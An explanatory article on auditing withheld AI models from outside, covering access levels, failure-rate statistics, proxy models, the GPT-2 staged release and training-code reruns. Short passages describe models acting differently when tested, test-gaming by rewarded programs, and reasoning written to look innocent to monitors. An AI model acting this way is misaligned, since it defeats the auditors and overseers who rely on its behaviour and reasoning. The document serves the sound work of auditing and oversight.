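# Auditing withheld AI models from outside: published code, smaller models and black-box access

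## What outsiders can examine when a model is withheld

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system against a standard, such as a law, a safety threshold or a claim by the system's developer. Governments and companies increasingly want outsiders to do these audits, since a developer under commercial pressure may overlook faults in its own product. But the developers of the strongest AI models keep them on their own servers and don't offer some of them to anyone else. An outsider who wants to check such a model has to use whatever is available: training or test code, a smaller or earlier model, an interface that returns answers to questions, or records of what the model did. Each of these supports only some conclusions about the model.

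### Weights, checkpoints, code and harnesses

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The architecture determines the form of the function, and the weights are the numerical values in it, which number in the billions or more in a large model. A training program starts with random weights, runs the network on a large amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Later rounds of training turn the raw predictor into an assistant that follows some instructions and refuses others, so a single project produces many checkpoints, which may behave quite differently.

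Training code is the program that trains a model, but it is only part of what determines the result. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "training recipe" for everything a developer can control, including architecture, training data, learning schedule and random seeds. Code published without the data leaves out the main part of that recipe. An outsider with the complete recipe for a leading model would still need tens of thousands of specialised chips to follow it, and the result would still vary somewhat at random.

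A test harness is the code that presents tasks to a model, manages its tools and memory, and scores the result. In a programming test, the harness gives the model the task, runs the commands it writes, returns their output, stops the attempt after a set number of steps, and checks the final program. A different step limit or a stricter check can change the score even if the model's weights stay the same.

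The public usually uses a model as part of a larger system. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported report for the British defence institute RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish the model (the trained network) from the system a company builds around it with an interface, data connections and safety filters. One model can be part of many systems with different risks. They also note that evaluators who test before release typically work on development checkpoints. These evaluators may therefore be testing different weights and filters from those customers later get.

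A model is usually called open if anyone can download its weights. A withheld model is one whose weights outsiders cannot obtain, even if they can send it questions.

### Kinds and levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took three terms from software testing and added two of their own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box" access:

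- Black-box access: the auditor can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also gets some limited signals from inside, such as the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next words.
- White-box access: the auditor can inspect and modify the weights, read the activations (the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to an answer), and train the model further, which is known as fine-tuning.
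- De facto white-box access: the auditor can run any white-box method on the model indirectly, but cannot copy the weights.
- Outside-the-box access: the auditor gets information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model, including source code, training data, documentation and the findings of internal tests.

Outside-the-box information, such as training code and internal test results, is separate from access to the model itself. An auditor could have all the training code but be unable to query the model, or have the full weights but be unable to tell from them which data the developer filtered out or what its testers found.

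Writers define black-, grey- and white-box access differently. Hurel and her co-authors include training data and development documents in white-box access. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box. They also count seeing the model's written-out reasoning as black-box access, although the reasoning plainly provides information beyond the answer and fits better under grey-box. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase "a grey-box audit" unless the auditor lists what they had access to.

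Charnock and colleagues treat model access, information and time as separate factors, then combine them into three access levels.

| | AL1 | AL2, in addition | AL3, in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries, earlier checkpoints, versions without refusal training, written-out reasoning, a switch for the safety filters | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data, output probabilities, control over sampling, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, full access to the filters |
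| Information | System prompt, topics included in and excluded from training, safety measures and their performance, the developer's assertions about its internal tests | Tool configurations, settings in use, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |

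Charnock and colleagues match their levels of access to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In 2024, Casper and colleagues found no publicly known outside audit of a leading closed model that had gone beyond queries and limited documentation. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with filter scores and design details. But Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box methods on a closed model, and the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received less than a week of access.

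Even AL1 gives more access than most outside researchers have. An academic with a paid account cannot get checkpoints or turn off the filters. Charnock and colleagues point out that filters on a commercial product can hide what the underlying model can do, and that query limits can keep results from reaching statistical significance. Extensive access of one kind also cannot make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with the complete training data could still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that might show up in the model's internals, and an evaluator with only five days cannot make much use of a thousand pages of documentation.

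### Four claims that an audit may address

Which of these kinds of access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is supposed to establish. The candidates fall under four headings:

1. The model can do X.
2. The model does not do X.
3. Model A is riskier than model B.
4. The developer trained or tested the model as it says.

One good example is enough to show that a model can do something, such as write a working attack on a piece of software. The auditor does have to check that the solution was not in the training data, that no human supplied the decisive hint, and that the scoring program did not accept an invalid solution. Showing that the model is reliable takes repeated trials. Black-box access is enough for all of this, although without the training data it is hard to rule out that the model had already seen the answer.

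Comparing the risk of two models requires the same tasks under the same harness, equal effort to elicit each model's best (or worst) behavior, and enough trials to tell the models apart. When failures are rare, this takes many trials. Suppose model A fails once in 10,000 uses and model B once in 100,000, so that A fails ten times as often. If an auditor gives each model 1,000 trials, A has about a 90% chance of showing no failures and B about 99%, so the auditor will most likely find no difference between them.

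Checking claims about the developer's conduct requires code, data, logs, dated test reports, and some way to tie these records to the weights in question. Questioning the model can occasionally expose a false statement, such as when a company says it removed a subject from the training data but the model's answers include obscure details about it. An answer that shows no knowledge of the subject is much weaker evidence that it was removed, since later training in refusal would produce such an answer too. Charnock and colleagues mention an arrangement in which OpenAI attested to the evaluation organisation METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This attestation is useful, but it is still the developer's word about tests that METR did not see in full.

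The remaining claim, that a model does not do X, is the one regulators and the public most want to hear and the hardest to support.

### Presence, absence and the rule of three

An auditor can show that a model can do X by finding one input that makes it do X. Showing by testing alone that the model never does X would require trying every possible input, and there are far too many. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can reveal failures in a black-box system but cannot guarantee that there are none, unless the auditor adds further assumptions. When a test finds no failure, either the failure does not exist or the auditor missed the input that triggers it, and the auditor cannot tell which from the answers alone.

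What a clean test does support is a limit on how often failures occur. Suppose the model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability that n trials in a row show no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A larger p makes a spotless run less likely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of a spotless run has sunk to 5%, so we set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and hence n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

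For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. This leaves np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, an auditor who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If people then use the model 10 million times, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate that high. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses, the auditor would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

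This is the favourable case, because the calculation makes three assumptions. If any of them is false, more trials of the same kind won't correct the error. The first is that the trials are independent. A thousand rewordings of the same ten questions may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and ten trials without a failure give an exact bound of about 26%. The second is that the trials resemble real use, both in the kinds of input and in their proportions. Real users include people who search deliberately for an input that breaks the model, and an average over ordinary questions doesn't measure how quickly they will succeed. The third is that the model behaves the same under test and in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, undermines this assumption. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, raised this concern about the low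 deception rates it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The auditor's starting presumption also matters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the auditor gives up the presumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the presumption is that the model complies with the rule, a clean result leaves it in place without confirming it, and the developer does best to disclose as little as possible. If the presumption is that the model does not comply, the developer has to provide evidence that it does.

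By the rule of three, a thousand clean trials are enough to reject, at the customary 5% level, the presumption that a model fails in at least 0.3% of uses. But if the standard forbids even one harmful answer to any input, no number of clean queries can reject the presumption that the model breaches it. Other evidence is needed, and Casper and colleagues look for it in the model's internals. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor could compare the model's answers to self-declared conservatives and liberals, prompt by prompt. But if no classifier could recover the user's politics from the model's internal state, that would be stronger evidence that the answers don't depend on it. They concede that a thorough analysis of this kind remains an open problem for large models.

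### From a small model to a large one

An outsider who cannot access the target model, the model the audit is meant to judge, may examine a proxy, which is a smaller, earlier or otherwise different model. The proxy often comes from the same model family, a set of models of several sizes that one developer built with closely related methods and data. A careful experiment on the proxy gives a sound result about the proxy, but whether that result holds for the target is a question of external validity.

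König and colleagues give this a formal statement. Let ψ be the training recipe of the large model and ψ′ a scaled-down version of it. Let a be some change to the recipe, such as extra mathematical text in the training data, and y an outcome such as the score on a reasoning test. The effect of the change, written τ, is the average outcome with it minus the average outcome without it. The small model is an externally valid stand-in if

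τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′),

that is, if the extra mathematics does as much for a model of 90 billion weights as for one of 1 billion. A weaker condition can also serve: the effect may change with size, provided that it changes in a predictable way. König and colleagues have in mind researchers who want to improve training. An auditor more often wants a level than an effect, say the rate at which a model assists with a dangerous request, but the difficulty is the same.

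Results from small models sometimes predict the performance of large ones very well. The developers of DeepSeek LLM accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from smaller models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. In other cases, the prediction failed once the composition of the training data changed. Abilities that appear only above a certain size are even harder to predict, because there is nothing to measure in models below that size. A small model that can't perform a dangerous task will pass every safety test for it, but those results don't show whether a larger version can perform it.

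König and colleagues insist that experiments on proxies alone cannot settle which of these situations one is in. Somebody has to check at the larger scale, which a developer can do. An outsider without access to the target can only rely on theory or on a record of similar predictions that proved correct, and that record is much better for prediction error in training than for most of the behaviour that auditors worry about. With even a modest black-box interface, an outsider can make a prediction from the small model and test it on the large one.

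### Is black-box access enough?

Cen and Alur, both computer scientists, argue that auditors need access to the trained model itself. The same training data, training procedure or architecture can yield many different models, depending on the other choices made in training. An auditor who has any of these can spot warning signs but cannot work out how the finished model behaves. That requires access to the trained model, and black-box access is the weakest form, so they regard it as the necessary minimum. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. It exposes few trade secrets, the same test can be used on many models, and auditors can try out situations that have not yet arisen.

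Cen and Alur go too far when they call the results of such audits "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". They are contrasting AI systems with human hiring staff, who can change their behavior for an inspector. But a model can also respond differently under test, and a developer can connect the auditor to something other than the product. Cen and Alur list the second problem, evidence that does not reflect the deployed system, among the questions for future work.

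Casper and colleagues object mainly to relying on black-box testing alone. From outside, an auditor cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Fine-tuning on a small number of examples can restore abilities that safety training had suppressed, but an auditor who may only ask questions cannot try this. White-box search also finds inputs that few people would think to type, often gibberish to a human reader. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both withheld models, began as white-box attacks on an open model, which researchers then tried on the closed ones. This use of proxies avoids the problem of external validity because researchers can test the attack directly on the target. Casper and colleagues also worry that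 a weak audit may do harm by leading people to trust a system more than they should.

Giving auditors more access carries risks. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and a version without refusal training would help a criminal who obtained it. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors can run white-box methods through a controlled interface, or on the developer's premises, without copying the weights. Experiments are needed to show how much the deeper access would help auditors in practice.

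The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. Cen and Alur say outright that it is not enough for every purpose, and they give an example of what it misses. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who could see the formula could have asked about it years earlier.

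Casper and colleagues still disagree with Cen and Alur about how much access auditors should request as a rule, and the answer depends on the claim being audited. New York City requires audits that compare automated hiring tools' selection rates by sex and race. Those rates are averages over a known group of applicants, and Cen and Alur reasonably doubt that anyone needs more than black-box access to estimate them. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument for greater access when the claim is that a leading model will never help build a weapon, because that claim concerns rare events under deliberate attack. Outsiders who have only published code or a smaller model lack even the minimum access Cen and Alur call for, and they need further evidence to connect their findings to the withheld model.

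## GPT-2 in 2019: studying the small versions first

Outsiders had little more than that to start with when the American company OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given the opening of a news story, it could often continue coherently for a page. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it published four versions over nine months, starting with the smallest. The company planned to learn from the small versions before deciding about the large ones. This makes GPT-2 an early trial of auditing by proxy. It is a useful one because researchers also tested the full model and OpenAI eventually released its weights.

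### What OpenAI published and when

In February, OpenAI published *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and released a technical paper, the smallest version of GPT-2 and the sampling code, which generates text from a trained model. It withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training code and the dataset. Outsiders could run, inspect and fine-tune the small model, but they had no public way to query the full model.

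| 2019 | Model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Sampling code, technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector of GPT-2's text |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the staged release, a template for sharing agreements |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

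(OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million, which OpenAI later put down to a counting error.)

In May, OpenAI released about 250,000 sample outputs for each combination of model and sampling settings. They included text from the two models that nobody could yet download, so any researcher could measure how hard the full model's writing was to detect. But a fixed set of samples doesn't show how a model responds to a researcher's own prompts.

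*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, explains that the stages gave the company time to "use findings from smaller models to inform the actions taken with larger ones". That plan works only if the findings carry over from one size to the next.

### What the partners needed permission for

From May, OpenAI also shared the two largest versions with selected researchers. It named four partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at uses by extremists. The University of Oregon was to develop tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was to study how well statistical methods detect text from fine-tuned versions of the model. The November report contains results from Cornell and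 Middlebury but none from Oregon or Texas.

Partners received a model under a signed agreement, sampled from the larger models through a secure interface, or did both. The standard agreement limited partners to approved research uses and required an update every four weeks. They had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and could publish only with OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse on safety grounds alone. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

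These terms are understandable for a company worried about leaks, but they gave the developer a say over what its auditors published. The Cornell work also shows how closely auditors and developer could be connected. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) disclose in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* that they got early access under a non-disclosure agreement and that Brundage worked for OpenAI. However, they published their data and code, so others can check the analysis.

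Other outsiders used only the public models. Solaiman and colleagues describe how Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter version to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing. They needed no agreement with OpenAI to do this, and their result showed that a GPT-2 model could help a fraudster. If a small model can do something harmful, a larger one from the same family probably can too, but if the small model had written unconvincing reviews, that would not have shown that the larger one would also fail.

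### How readers rated the stories

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch had GPT-2 continue the opening of a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. In their first surveys they kept the best two to four stories out of every 20 or 25, as a propagandist with time to spare might do. About 66% of readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible, compared with around 75% for the two larger models, which was statistically similar to the rating of the real article.

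The model sizes are harder to compare than these figures suggest. According to the study's *Appendix* (2020), the surveys for the three models ran on different days. The 355-million model always had two sentences of the real article to continue, while the 1.5-billion model sometimes had only one. Hand-picking the best stories also hides how bad the rest are.

Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study without hand-picking the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, and a program removed advertisements and similar stray text. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added up the three ratings and rescaled the sum to a range of 1 to 10.

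| Model | Mean credibility |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Each step up roughly doubled the size of the model. The first raised the score by 0.65, a statistically significant increase, and the second by 0.19, which was not significant. An outsider who knew only the two smaller models' scores and assumed that every doubling adds the same amount would have predicted about 7.3 for the full model, which was too high and therefore too pessimistic.

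The ratings suggest that the curve flattened because the larger models gained mainly in accuracy, while readers cared more about whether a story was plausible. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, the Cornell team report that readers who spotted factual and grammatical errors could still conclude that a story was authentic. No respondent in the second study suggested that a machine had written the text, although one story from the 355-million-parameter model described two nuclear wars between America and North Korea.

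OpenAI gave the small difference between the two largest models as a reason for releasing the full one in November. That is a fair point about readers, but weak evidence that the full model was no more open to misuse. A difference that isn't statistically significant with 200 people per model may still be real, and Kreps and McCain expected this one to become significant with more respondents. They also reported that the best stories from the full model did better, but this rested on 19 perfect scores against 14, a difference of five people. Every story started from the same article, so the study provides little evidence about other subjects.

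An earlier version of OpenAI's report said that the 774-million-parameter model sometimes beat the full 1.5-billion-parameter model on quality. After the second study, Solaiman and colleagues corrected this to say that the full model was generally better. They could do so only because somebody had tested the full model itself.

### How hard the text was to detect

Model size had its clearest effect on detection. OpenAI's researchers built a simple detector that compares how often words and pairs of words occur, and tested it on an even mix of human and machine text, so guessing would be right half the time. They also varied the sampling, either letting the model draw any word in proportion to the probability it assigned or limiting it to the 40 most likely words.

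| Sampling | Accuracy on the 124-million model | Accuracy on the 1.5-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Any word | 88% | 74% |
| 40 likeliest words | 97% | 93% |

The detector made more than twice as many errors on the largest model as on the smallest, under both settings. Anyone who had tested it only on the model released in February would have greatly overestimated how well it worked on the largest. The sampling setting mattered at least as much. For the full model, allowing any word instead of only the 40 likeliest lowered the detector's accuracy by 19 percentage points. A proxy test can therefore mislead even on the right model, if the model's users choose different settings from the testers.

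OpenAI built a stronger detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a separate language model, and it recognised about 95% of the full model's text. Detectors trained on text from a large version of GPT-2 also worked well on smaller versions, but those trained on a small version did worse on larger ones. A detector trained on the small model that was public in February would therefore have been weakest against the full model, which was the one people were worried about. OpenAI largely solved this problem in May by releasing outputs from the full model, which anyone could use to train a detector.

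Even 95% accuracy is not enough for a website to rely on. If 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it will catch 9,500 machine posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. OpenAI thought in August that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or higher, and recommended also using other clues, such as how quickly an account posts.

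### Extremist text and bias

Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie, working at Middlebury, collected texts from four extremist currents: white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each collection, used each copy to generate roughly 50 passages on the greatest danger facing the world, and analysed the passages' vocabulary. The passages fell into fairly clear ideological groups and used the terms of their sources, though the white supremacist model once produced an attack on Christianity.

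This is good evidence that GPT-2 could imitate extremist writing. It doesn't show whether the imitation would persuade anyone, and the Middlebury team had only planned a survey on how well people could tell it from real extremist writing. They also don't state which size of GPT-2 they used, so we can't tell from their result whether the full model made better propaganda than the version anyone could download in February.

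They also tried an existing detector on the fine-tuned models' text. It identified only a small share of that text as machine-written, but it classified nearly all the human text correctly. They argued that if it flagged even one or two percent of an account's posts, experts would have reason for suspicion. That follows only if the detector almost never flags human text. If it wrongly flags 1% of human posts, an innocent account could look just as suspicious, and the Middlebury sample was too small to rule out that error rate.

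OpenAI's own researchers tested for bias by giving the 774-million-parameter and 1.5-billion-parameter models the beginnings of sentences, such as "The criminal", and sorting at least 100 continuations of each by the sex, race or religion mentioned. Both models tended to describe criminals as male and to connect God with Christianity. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two models except in language. Given a sentence in Bangla, the larger model more often produced text in Bangla or related languages, although much of it was gibberish.

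In this test, the bias findings from the 774-million-parameter model mostly held for the full model, but the test could detect only large differences. With 100 continuations from each model, a share near one half has to move by about 14 percentage points before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers also published no such comparison for the two smallest models, the only ones the public had until August.

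### Rebuilding the model

Some outsiders did not wait for OpenAI to release the full model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter version. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that the work took about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. That excludes the largest cost, computing time, which Google donated through a research programme. He had already published a model slightly larger than the biggest one OpenAI had released by then, and he planned to publish the full-size one on July 1 unless someone persuaded him not to.

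Leahy had to guess at much of the training process because OpenAI had not published its training code. He was unsure, for example, how the learning rate changed during training. He used a different optimiser (the method that adjusts the weights) because the original one took up too much memory. He also collected his own web pages and favoured long texts.

His model turned out to be much weaker than the original. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of N words is

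exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it. A model that always hesitated evenly between 20 words would have a perplexity of 20, so lower is better. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model*, Leahy gives these results on three standard collections of text:

| | WikiText2 | LAMBADA | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | 18.67 | 8.63 | 36.51 |
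| Leahy's model | 43.79 | 109.47 | 202.29 |

He admitted that his first measurements had been faulty, partly because he had let training and test data mix, and that OpenAI had helped him learn how his model actually performed. He suspected that its text was no better than that of OpenAI's smallest model. He decided against releasing it, partly because it might give someone else a head start. He thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them, but in the notes to his code, which survive in a copy of the repository called *GPT2*, he says that he never matched the original and doesn't know why.

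Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better. They adapted the published code of GROVER, a similar model built to write and detect fake news, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using an estimated $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), they and their colleagues report perplexities similar to those of OpenAI's model on most of the text collections they tried. They published the model in August, before OpenAI released its largest version.

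They had also been guessing about the data, and several attempts to get details from OpenAI failed. Later they looked at the 260,000 training documents that OpenAI had published, a small sample of the real data, and found that, unlike OpenAI, they had thrown out short documents and kept long ones whole. The sample didn't show how much these differences mattered.

The Brown model showed that people outside a large laboratory could build something close to GPT-2, which was direct evidence against the idea that withholding the weights would keep such models rare. It showed much less about GPT-2 itself, because two models can predict text equally well on average and still differ in their biases or in the passages they have memorised, which depend on the particular documents each was trained on. An auditor who had run the Cornell surveys on Leahy's model, believing it to be equivalent, would probably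 have underestimated how credible the original's output was. A comparison with the original's scores exposed the problem.

The students' dataset remained in use after the dispute ended. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported close to 500,000 downloads a month.

### Looking for misuse in public forums

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It based this mainly on monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns before. OpenAI's researchers found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, mostly in the weeks after its announcement, and most of the people involved seemed to know little about the technology. The researchers found no sign that anyone was writing software to do it.

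Watching forums catches people who discuss their plans in public. It would miss a spammer who keeps quiet, a criminal group on a private channel or a government agency, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out such users. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The forums would not reveal fake articles that someone had already published undetected either, and OpenAI's own detection results suggest that these would have been hard to catch. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these observations, as one can with the rule of three, because nobody knows how many misusers there were or what share of them a watcher would have noticed.

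OpenAI did not stress a more basic difficulty. The public did not have its 1.5-billion-parameter model until November, so activity in the forums could only reflect the smaller versions and the rebuilt ones. If the 355-million-parameter model was too unreliable to be useful to spammers, the lack of observed misuse would have been a poor guide to how they would use a more reliable model.

### Was the delay worth it?

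Critics complained that OpenAI was keeping independent researchers from scrutinising the model. An essay in the online magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that withholding it was harmful and unnecessary for safety. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard made the case for release because he thought it had received little careful attention, though he did not claim to know the right answer. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers dismissed the episode as a publicity stunt.

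OpenAI called its decision to withhold the weights an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some researchers would be able to reproduce the model, but the decision would limit who could do so at first and give everyone else time to think. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, supported the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that researchers have to consider how people will misuse what they publish.

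The delay bought only a little time. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. By November, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that holding back the full model was no longer workable, since motivated people could rebuild it.

The critics were largely right about scrutiny. For most of the nine months, only OpenAI and its chosen partners could run the full model, and half of those partners had no results in the final report. Publishing the weights in February would have let hundreds of researchers run surveys like Cornell's. But OpenAI could not have taken the weights back if those surveys had turned out badly, which is the best argument for testing first. That argument supports giving outsiders early access to the full model more than it supports releasing small ones. The small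 models showed what GPT-2 could do at a minimum, but OpenAI had to test the largest version to learn how much more persuasive or harder to detect it was.

OpenAI seems to have been too worried about the danger of GPT-2, although, for the reasons above, the absence of visible harm is weak evidence of this. Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on it in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him as saying that one can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong, and that he was uneasy about using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present. Clark stood by one recommendation from the 2019 announcement, that governments should monitor AI systems more systematically. By 2024, the 124-million-parameter version that OpenAI had released first was cheap to reproduce. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M)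 in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes software that trains it from scratch in an hour and a half.

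## Training code: what one recipe settles and what it leaves open

With OpenAI's training code, Leahy and the Brown students could have avoided some of their guessing about GPT-2. They still could not have learned from the code how GPT-2 behaves, because the same code can produce different models, and a reader cannot tell whether a developer ran the code it published.

### What a reader can see

Training code for a modern assistant usually covers several stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict text. The code for this stage sets the objective, which is typically to minimize the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the piece of text that came next. The code may also filter the data, for example by removing web pages that contain certain words. Developers then usually train the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and after that with reinforcement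 learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a simple rule or another language model with written instructions.

Training code can reveal flaws in how a model is graded. If the grader for a programming task gives full marks to any program that passes a fixed list of tests, training will reward a program that merely recognises those tests. But the code doesn't show whether the model ever wrote such a program. A reader can see the rule for removing documents about dangerous viruses, but not how many the rule missed. The code may also leave out the grading model's weights and the settings for a particular run.

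The code, the data and the settings aren't enough to determine the result of training, which also depends on the random seed. This number starts the program's random number generator and so sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training data.

### Fifty runs of one recipe

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured how much difference the seed makes. They used Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, which had published the code, data and weights. They chose five sizes, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and trained nine more models of each, changing only the seed. Together with the five originals, this gave them 50 runs of one recipe, each with 154 checkpoints.

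Models of the same size mostly got similar scores on eight multiple-choice tests, so a rerun was usually a good guide to the average score. It was a much poorer guide to individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of different runs using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If each question has four options and the models choose them equally often, pₑ is 0.25 and pₒ comes to about 0.63, so two runs with nearly the same score would disagree on more than a third of the questions. Stronger models that get most questions right would have less room to disagree.

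Results on tests of gender bias also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this more to the tests, which are short and contain poor questions, than to real differences between the models. Either way, an auditor could not tell from one rerun how biased the original model was.

Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with scores more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were among the ten 410-million-weight models, and both had sudden jumps in their training error. An auditor who happened to pick one of those two seeds might have accused an honest developer of exaggerating. The outlier rate at that size was 20%, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 56%. None of the 40 smaller models was an outlier, which by the rule of three puts their rate below about 7.5%.

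Van der Wal and colleagues tracked statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance, from checkpoint to checkpoint, and found that the two outliers began to go wrong long before their test scores fell. The healthy runs passed through the same phases in order, while the outliers entered one phase too early and later fell back. Someone with only the final weights could not have seen this. The method is less useful as an early warning, because it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

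### What a single rerun is worth

Suppose a developer publishes its code and data and reports a test score, and an auditor trains the model once to check it. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, roughly in a bell curve, then the developer's score and the auditor's both vary, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 · σ. At the usual 5% level, the auditor can treat a gap as suspicious only if it exceeds

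1.96 · √2 · σ ≈ 2.8σ.

If σ is one percentage point, a gap of 2.5 points is therefore no evidence of a false report. But an auditor can't estimate σ from one run, and runs like the two outliers don't fit a bell curve. A developer can also train several models and release the best, and then a faithful rerun will tend to score lower than the released one.

A single rerun can show that the recipe works, and a very large gap between the rerun and the released model would justify asking the developer for an explanation. But one rerun can't establish whether the released model has a rare flaw. Van der Wal and colleagues did not test for rare flaws, and their models had not gone through the later training that teaches an assistant to refuse requests.

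These results all come from very small models. The largest had about a quarter as many weights as the full GPT-2, and van der Wal and colleagues say they could not afford to repeat larger runs. Their figures are therefore not a reliable guide to a leading model of 2026. The results also give little reason to expect larger models to vary less, since both outliers were of the largest size tested. Few outsiders could afford even one rerun of a leading model, so outsiders would have to rely on the developer for an estimate of how much reruns vary.

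### Did the graders see the reasoning?

Code is more useful when the claim is about the training process. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of cheating or deception. If a grader penalizes reasoning that looks bad during training, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behavior. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning hidden from graders, and outsiders may want to know whether they succeeded.

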